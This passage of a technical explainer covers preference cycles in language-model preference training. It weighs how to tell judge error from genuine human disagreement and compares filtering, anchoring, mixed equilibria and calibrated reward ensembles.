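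These calculations cover only random error. If the judge is biased, more comparisons make its verdicts look more certain without correcting the bias, so the developer should also repeat the important comparisons with people or a different judge.

#### Train an opponent

The table gives a lower bound on exploitability without any further training. Each of the three checkpoints loses to one of the others 80% of the time, so each has an exploitability of at least 0.3. Training from the first checkpoint to the third has not reduced this bound.

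Opponents outside the table may do better than those in it. To look for one, the developer freezes a checkpoint, trains a new policy solely to beat it, and measures the new policy's win rate on fresh prompts. That win rate is only a lower bound on what the best opponent could achieve, since a weak result may mean that the new policy needed more training. Omidshafiei and colleagues describe exact exploitability as intractable in large games. In Go, programs with years of self-play training lost to opponents that researchers trained specifically to beat them.

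High exploitability doesn't prove circling either, since a policy that has barely started learning is also easy to beat. The trend is more informative, provided every opponent gets the same amount of training. If exploitability falls from checkpoint to checkpoint, the policy is probably approaching an equilibrium. If it stays high, the win table helps show whether the policy is circling or has settled at the equilibrium of a game with a strong KL penalty. A circling policy will keep beating its recent predecessors, while a settled one will roughly tie with them.

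## Which fixes preserve disagreement and which erase it

Developers can stop training from circling with fixes such as deleting cyclic comparisons, keeping the policy closer to its reference model, or training towards a mixed equilibrium. Removing a cycle loses nothing of value if the judge's mistakes caused it, but it hides disagreement if the cycle arose because people want different things.

### One matrix, several causes

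The three equal groups in the Condorcet paradox rank the options, from best to worst, as C, B, A; B, A, C; and A, C, B, so B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, each with probability 2/3.

A single unreliable judge with no ranking can produce the same matrix by picking B over A, C over B and A over C with probability 2/3 each time. People with firm but cyclic preferences can produce it too, if two thirds of them always prefer B to A, C to B and A to C, and the other third always have the opposite preferences. A method that takes only the preference matrix as input has to treat all three cases alike.

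A single judge who picks at random with the right probabilities can reproduce any matrix, so the matrix alone can't prove that people disagree. It can sometimes prove that judgements were inconsistent. For example, consistent rankings can't produce probabilities that total more than 2 around a cycle of three.

Even if everyone is consistent, the matrix usually leaves open what people want, as an earlier example showed for tied pairs. The same happens with cycles. In both of these populations, B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, each 60% of the time:

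| Ranking, best to worst | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| C, B, A | 26.7% | 40% |
| B, A, C | 26.7% | 20% |
| A, C, B | 26.7% | 20% |
| A, B, C | 6.7% | 20% |
| B, C, A | 6.7% | 0% |
| C, A, B | 6.7% | 0% |

In the first population, each output is the favourite of a third of people. In the second, A and C are each the favourite of 40% and B of only 20%. Any blend of the two populations has the same matrix. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier proofs that infinitely many mixtures of individual preferences can fit the same matrix, so more anonymous comparisons would not distinguish them. The cycle with 2/3 majorities is an exception. Its three majority shares add up to exactly 2, so everyone with a consistent ranking must agree with two of the three majorities, and only three equal groups fit.

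Researchers often assume what causes preference cycles. Liu and colleagues assume that every labeller has a strict ranking, so any cycle in a population must come from disagreement between labellers. Yu and colleagues, who developed the ELSPR filter for cyclic data, attribute cycles in model judges' verdicts largely to low-quality data with ambiguous pairs. Each explanation is plausible for the data it was meant to cover, but neither can be tested with a preference matrix alone.

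### Data that can separate noise from disagreement

The three causes of the 2/3 cycle differ in what happens when the same person answers more than one question.

| Cause of the 2/3 cycle | Same answer when asked one pair twice | Cyclic answers when asked all three pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Three groups with fixed rankings | 100% | 0% |
| Judges who pick at random, 2 to 1 | 56% | 33% |
| Firm cyclic preferences, two thirds in one direction | 100% | 100% |

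For the random judges, two answers match with probability (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9, and three answers form a cycle with probability (2/3)³ + (1/3)³ = 1/3.

Real people both disagree and make mistakes, and repeated questions can measure how much of each there is. Let q be one person's own probability of preferring i to j, which averages to P(i, j) over the population. Two answers from the same person match more often than two answers from different people, and the gap is

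[1 − 2E(q(1 − q))] − [1 − 2P(i, j)(1 − P(i, j))] = 2 Var(q).

The gap is zero if everyone has the same q, and grows as people differ. If members of the three groups each give the wrong answer 10% of the time, one person's answers to a repeated question match 82% of the time, while two people's answers match about 54% of the time. A hundred repeated questions would be enough to detect a gap that large. People may remember their earlier answer, so it helps to wait before repeating a question. Reversing the order of the pair the second time keeps position bias from being mistaken for a firm preference.

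Asking someone to compare the same pair repeatedly can't distinguish a firm ranking from firm cyclic preferences, because the person gives the same answer every time in either case. To tell them apart, the developer needs the same person's comparisons of different pairs.

If people are consistent, two comparisons per person are enough to find the size of every group when there are three outputs. Anyone who prefers C to B and B to A must rank the outputs C, B, A, so the share of people who give both answers is the share with that ranking. That share would be 26.7% in the first population above and 40% in the second. The same method works for the other five rankings. The developer needs to know that two answers came from the same person, but not who that person is.

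This simple method doesn't extend to many outputs. Ten outputs have more than 3.6 million possible rankings, while pairs of comparisons give fewer than 4,000 probabilities. Results for larger problems therefore assume some structure, such as each person's score for a response being a linear function of its features. In their survey of social choice and alignment, Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions of this kind, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the whole distribution of preference types. One comparison per annotator isn't enough to distinguish a population that is indifferent between two responses from one evenly split between strong opposing views.

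The survey also describes a result for questions that ask for the best of three outputs. With only three outputs, these questions help because people who prefer A to B either rank A first or rank the outputs C, A, B. Subtracting the share who pick A as the best of the three from the share who prefer A to B therefore gives the share with the ranking C, A, B. This works even if different people answer the two questions. Response times also provide information, and the developer can record them without asking anything extra.

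### What each fix gives the three groups

Suppose the cycle does come from three equal groups, and each person values their first choice at 1, their second at 1/2 and their last at 0.

If the policy always gives C, the group that ranks C first gets its first choice, the A, C, B group its second and the B, A, C group its last, for values of 1, 1/2 and 0. A uniform lottery gives each person their first, second and last choice a third of the time each, so everyone has an expected value of 1/2. The average is 1/2 in both cases. Fitting a separate policy to each group gives everyone their first choice and raises the average to 1.

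| Fix | Does it stabilise training? | What the three groups get | Is the disagreement still visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove cyclic comparisons | Yes, if no cycle remains | One output for everyone, or whatever the reference policy gives | No |
| Fit one score | Yes, until the developer refits it | Usually one output for everyone | No |
| Stronger anchor | Yes, if strong enough | Roughly what the reference policy gives | No, the shares mostly reflect the reference |
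| Less on-policy data | Yes, with a fixed reference and little enough of it | Depends on the source of the old data | No, the shares partly reflect that source |
| Mixed equilibrium | Yes, with a method that converges | Each choice a third of the time | Only to someone who samples many answers |
| A reward for each group or user | Yes, because no group has a cycle | Everyone's first choice | To the developer, but users may see only their own side |
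| Calibrated reward ensemble | Yes, because each reward is a ranking | Depends on how the developer deploys it | Yes, in the weights of the rewards |

### Removing cyclic data

ELSPR treats each set of pairwise verdicts as a graph in which an arrow between two responses shows which one won. It finds groups in which the arrows lead from any response to any other, because these groups contain the cycles. It then removes the comparisons that make the preferences intransitive and fine-tunes a model judge on the rest.

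Yu and colleagues report that judges trained on the filtered data had 13.8% less non-transitivity on the AlpacaEval benchmark. Structural entropy, their measure of how unclear the preferences are overall, fell by 0.088. Part of the improvement may come from a reduction in position bias, because position bias also raises their measure of non-transitivity.

Human annotators agreed with one another on 34.4% of the discarded data and 52.6% of the rest. The model's verdicts matched human verdicts 51.2% of the time on the discarded data and 80.6% on the rest.

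The low agreement between annotators fits either explanation. In the three-group population, two random people agree on a pair 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The model's poor match with people is better evidence of judge error, because it suggests that the discarded verdicts contained little information about anyone's preferences. But a model would also match people poorly on questions that divide them, so asking the same annotators the same questions again would be a more direct test.

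When judge error causes the cycles, there is a good case for removing them. For the earlier judge with a clear ranking and a 10% error rate, 37% of the verdicts in cyclic triples are wrong. Discarding those triples lowers the error rate in the remaining data to 7.4%. Asking the judge about each pair three times and taking the majority verdict would lower it to 2.8%, but would take three times as many judgements.

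If the filter removes every comparison in the three groups' majority cycle, the policy has nothing to learn from and stays at its reference. If it removes only the comparisons between A and C, the remaining data rank C above B and B above A, so the first group's ranking becomes the ranking for everyone. Which majority to delete is an arbitrary choice, because all three are equally strong.

Filtering raw verdicts can weaken a cycle without removing it. Suppose a different random person judges each pair in a triple, and the developer discards the triples whose verdicts form a cycle. This removes a third of the triples. In the rest, B beats A, C beats B and A beats C each 56% of the time, down from 67%. Every remaining triple is transitive, so a developer who checked only the triples would wrongly conclude that the cycle had gone, but the pooled majorities still form one.

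One can also leave a comparison undecided without treating it as bad data. *Selective Preference Aggregation* (Kadekodi, McTavish and Ustun) builds a partial order that leaves outputs unranked wherever people disagree. For the three groups, it could leave A, B and C unranked relative to each other while still placing all three above an output that everyone dislikes. The missing rankings record the disagreement, but a policy still needs some other rule for choosing among the unranked outputs.

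### Fitting one score

With equal sampling, the three outputs have equal Borda scores, so which one gets the highest fitted score depends on chance, as in the *Jackpot!* experiment. A user couldn't tell from the policy's answers that two thirds of the population prefer one of the other outputs.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* notes that early stopping or a KL penalty can soften this outcome, but only by keeping the policy closer to a pretrained model that may not be aligned with anyone's preferences.

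A single score works better when a compromise is available. Suppose we add an output D that is everyone's second choice. D then beats each of A, B and C two to one in pairwise comparisons. This makes it a Condorcet winner, and it also has the highest Borda score under equal sampling, so a fitted score and the preference game both select it. Unlike an election with a fixed list of candidates, a language model can write a new answer that takes all three views into account.

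The survey by Halpern and colleagues describes this preference for broad acceptability as typical of the Borda rule, which favours answers that no group strongly opposes. Critics object that the rule rewards bland answers over distinctive ones. Pairwise data can't show whether D is a good compromise or merely inoffensive, because they don't record whether a second choice is worth nearly as much as the first or hardly more than the last.

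### A stronger anchor or less on-policy data

Chen and colleagues recommend stabilising repeated training by anchoring the policy more firmly to a fixed reference, or by making smaller updates with less on-policy data. Neither method requires knowing what caused the cycle, and both use settings that most pipelines already have.

With a uniform reference and a strong enough anchor, the policy settles at a probability of one third each for A, B and C. The mixed equilibrium gives the three groups the same lottery, but here the preferences did not produce it. The policy would settle at the same place if the cycle ran in the opposite direction, or if everyone were indifferent.

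The difference is clear with a less even reference, such as one that gives A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. With this reference fixed, fully on-policy sampling and β = 1, training on the same 2/3 cycle ends at about 80% A, 11% B and 9% C. The policy favours A because the reference did, even though the three groups are still equal in size.

A strong anchor also makes the policy underrepresent agreement. If 90% of people prefer one of two outputs, a policy with β = 1 and a uniform reference produces that output only 60% of the time. So variety in a policy's outputs isn't evidence that training has preserved anyone's views.

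Training on older comparison data is more stable because the opponents are fixed, but the mix of opponents can determine which response wins, as it does when developers fit a score. If the opponents all come from a source that produces A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, then with β = 5 and a fixed uniform reference, the policy settles at about 30% A, 53% B and 17% C.

### A mixed equilibrium

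The mixed equilibrium derives its lottery from the preferences, so it doesn't depend on a reference policy or on old data. Halpern and colleagues write that in a cycle, the lottery "records the unresolved disagreement". This seems right for the three groups, since no group has a better claim than the others and each gets its favourite equally often.

The equilibrium preserves only some of the disagreement, though. It gives each output a probability of one third in both populations with the 60% cycle, even though only 20% of people in the second have B as their favourite. As an earlier section showed, when there are only two outputs, the one preferred by a 51% majority gets all the probability, so the equilibrium reflects disagreement only when the majorities conflict.

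A user who asks once gets A, B or C, with no sign that the other answers were equally likely. A developer would have to sample many answers to the same prompt to notice the split, and could not tell from those samples alone whether people disagree or the judge is erratic.

If the cycle comes from random errors in judging equally good answers, mixing those answers does little harm. A biased judge is a bigger problem, because the mix may then include answers that a better judge would have rejected.

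### Separate and personalised rewards

If the developer knows which group each annotator belongs to, the cycle disappears, because each group has a consistent ranking. An ordinary reward model can represent that ranking, and a policy trained with that model has a best output to converge to. A new user in the three-group population would reveal their group by answering at most two comparisons.

Real groups are harder to find. Developers can sort annotators by demographics or by the pattern of their answers, but Halpern and colleagues point out that people with the same recorded traits can still disagree sharply, and that the same person's preferences can change with context. Small groups may also provide too little data. Methods that personalise to each user need less data from each person because they share most of the model between users and estimate only a few numbers per person, such as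 the weights on a set of common rewards.

#### Reward ensembles without annotator identities

Halpern and colleagues propose learning several reward functions from anonymous comparisons. Each function ranks the responses and has a weight. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the functions that rank the first higher equals the share of people who prefer it. They measure the error as the average squared difference between this weight and this share.

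Three equally weighted rewards, one for each group's ranking, fit the 2/3 cycle with zero error. The best single reward predicts probabilities of 1, 1 and 0 for the three pairs, but the true probability is 2/3 for each, so its average squared error is 2/9.

The ensemble can be small. If we draw k people at random and use their rankings as the rewards, the expected squared error on each pair is P(i, j)(1 − P(i, j))/k, which is at most 1/(4k). At least one draw must do as well as the average, so 25 rewards are enough for a mean squared error of 0.01, or a typical error of 10 percentage points.

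Finding the ensemble is difficult because the developer never sees anyone's full ranking. Halpern and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated ensemble, even for a single prompt with every preference probability known. Such an algorithm could also decide whether a preference matrix could have come from people with consistent preferences, which is hard when there are many outputs. In practice, they add reward models one at a time and train each to correct the remaining error. The resulting ensembles had lower calibration error than the best possible single reward.

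Calibration also gives a partial check for inconsistent judgements. No ensemble can match the A, B, C matrix, because its total of 2.6 is above the limit for consistent rankings. The best fit misses each probability by 0.2. If a large error remains after adding more rewards, the judgements may contain cycles that disagreement can't explain, or the training method may have failed to find a better ensemble.

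A calibrated ensemble may not contain the views of real people. An ensemble built from either population fits the 60% cycle perfectly, so the developer can't tell which one is right. Halpern and colleagues accept this and aim for any ensemble that matches the data.

#### Choosing how to use the ensemble

After training a policy for each reward, the developer can use the policies in several ways:

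- **Show several answers.** Each person in the three groups sees their favourite next to the other two. The developer can also combine the answers into one consensus statement, which might play the role of D.
- **Let the user choose.** Each person gets their first choice, provided they can say or show what they want.
- **Draw one policy at random.** With the weights as probabilities, the three groups get the same uniform lottery as at the mixed equilibrium. With only two outputs, this method works like random dictatorship, so a 51–49 split in opinion gives a 51–49 split in answers.

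Halpern and colleagues also show how to remove rewards that disagree unusually often with the population, while limiting the increase in calibration error. None of the three groups would count as an outlier, because their rankings all disagree with a random person equally often. But suppose 95% of people share one ranking and 5% have the reverse. The minority's reward disagrees with a random person 95% of the time, and the majority's only 5% of the time, so the strictest version of the test would remove the minority's. The average squared error would rise only to 0.0025. Removing outliers can keep extreme views out of the ensemble, but the test can't distinguish harmful views from ones that are merely unusual.

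#### The costs of personalisation

Giving everyone their first choice has risks that preference data don't show. Both the survey and the ensemble paper warn that personalisation can reinforce people's existing views and narrow the information they see. The ensemble paper adds that it can increase polarisation, and gives this as one reason to keep ensembles small. With a few shared policies, each person still gets answers written for many people.

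The risk of fitting a separate policy to each group depends on the question. People who want different writing styles lose little by getting different answers. On a factual question, the policies could tell all three groups what they already believe. Showing users several answers avoids some of this risk, but it gives them more to read and requires the developer to run several policies for each prompt.

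Personalisation also can't help when everyone has to share the result, as with a public statement or a rule for all three groups. The developer then has to choose one output, draw one at random or look for a compromise like D.
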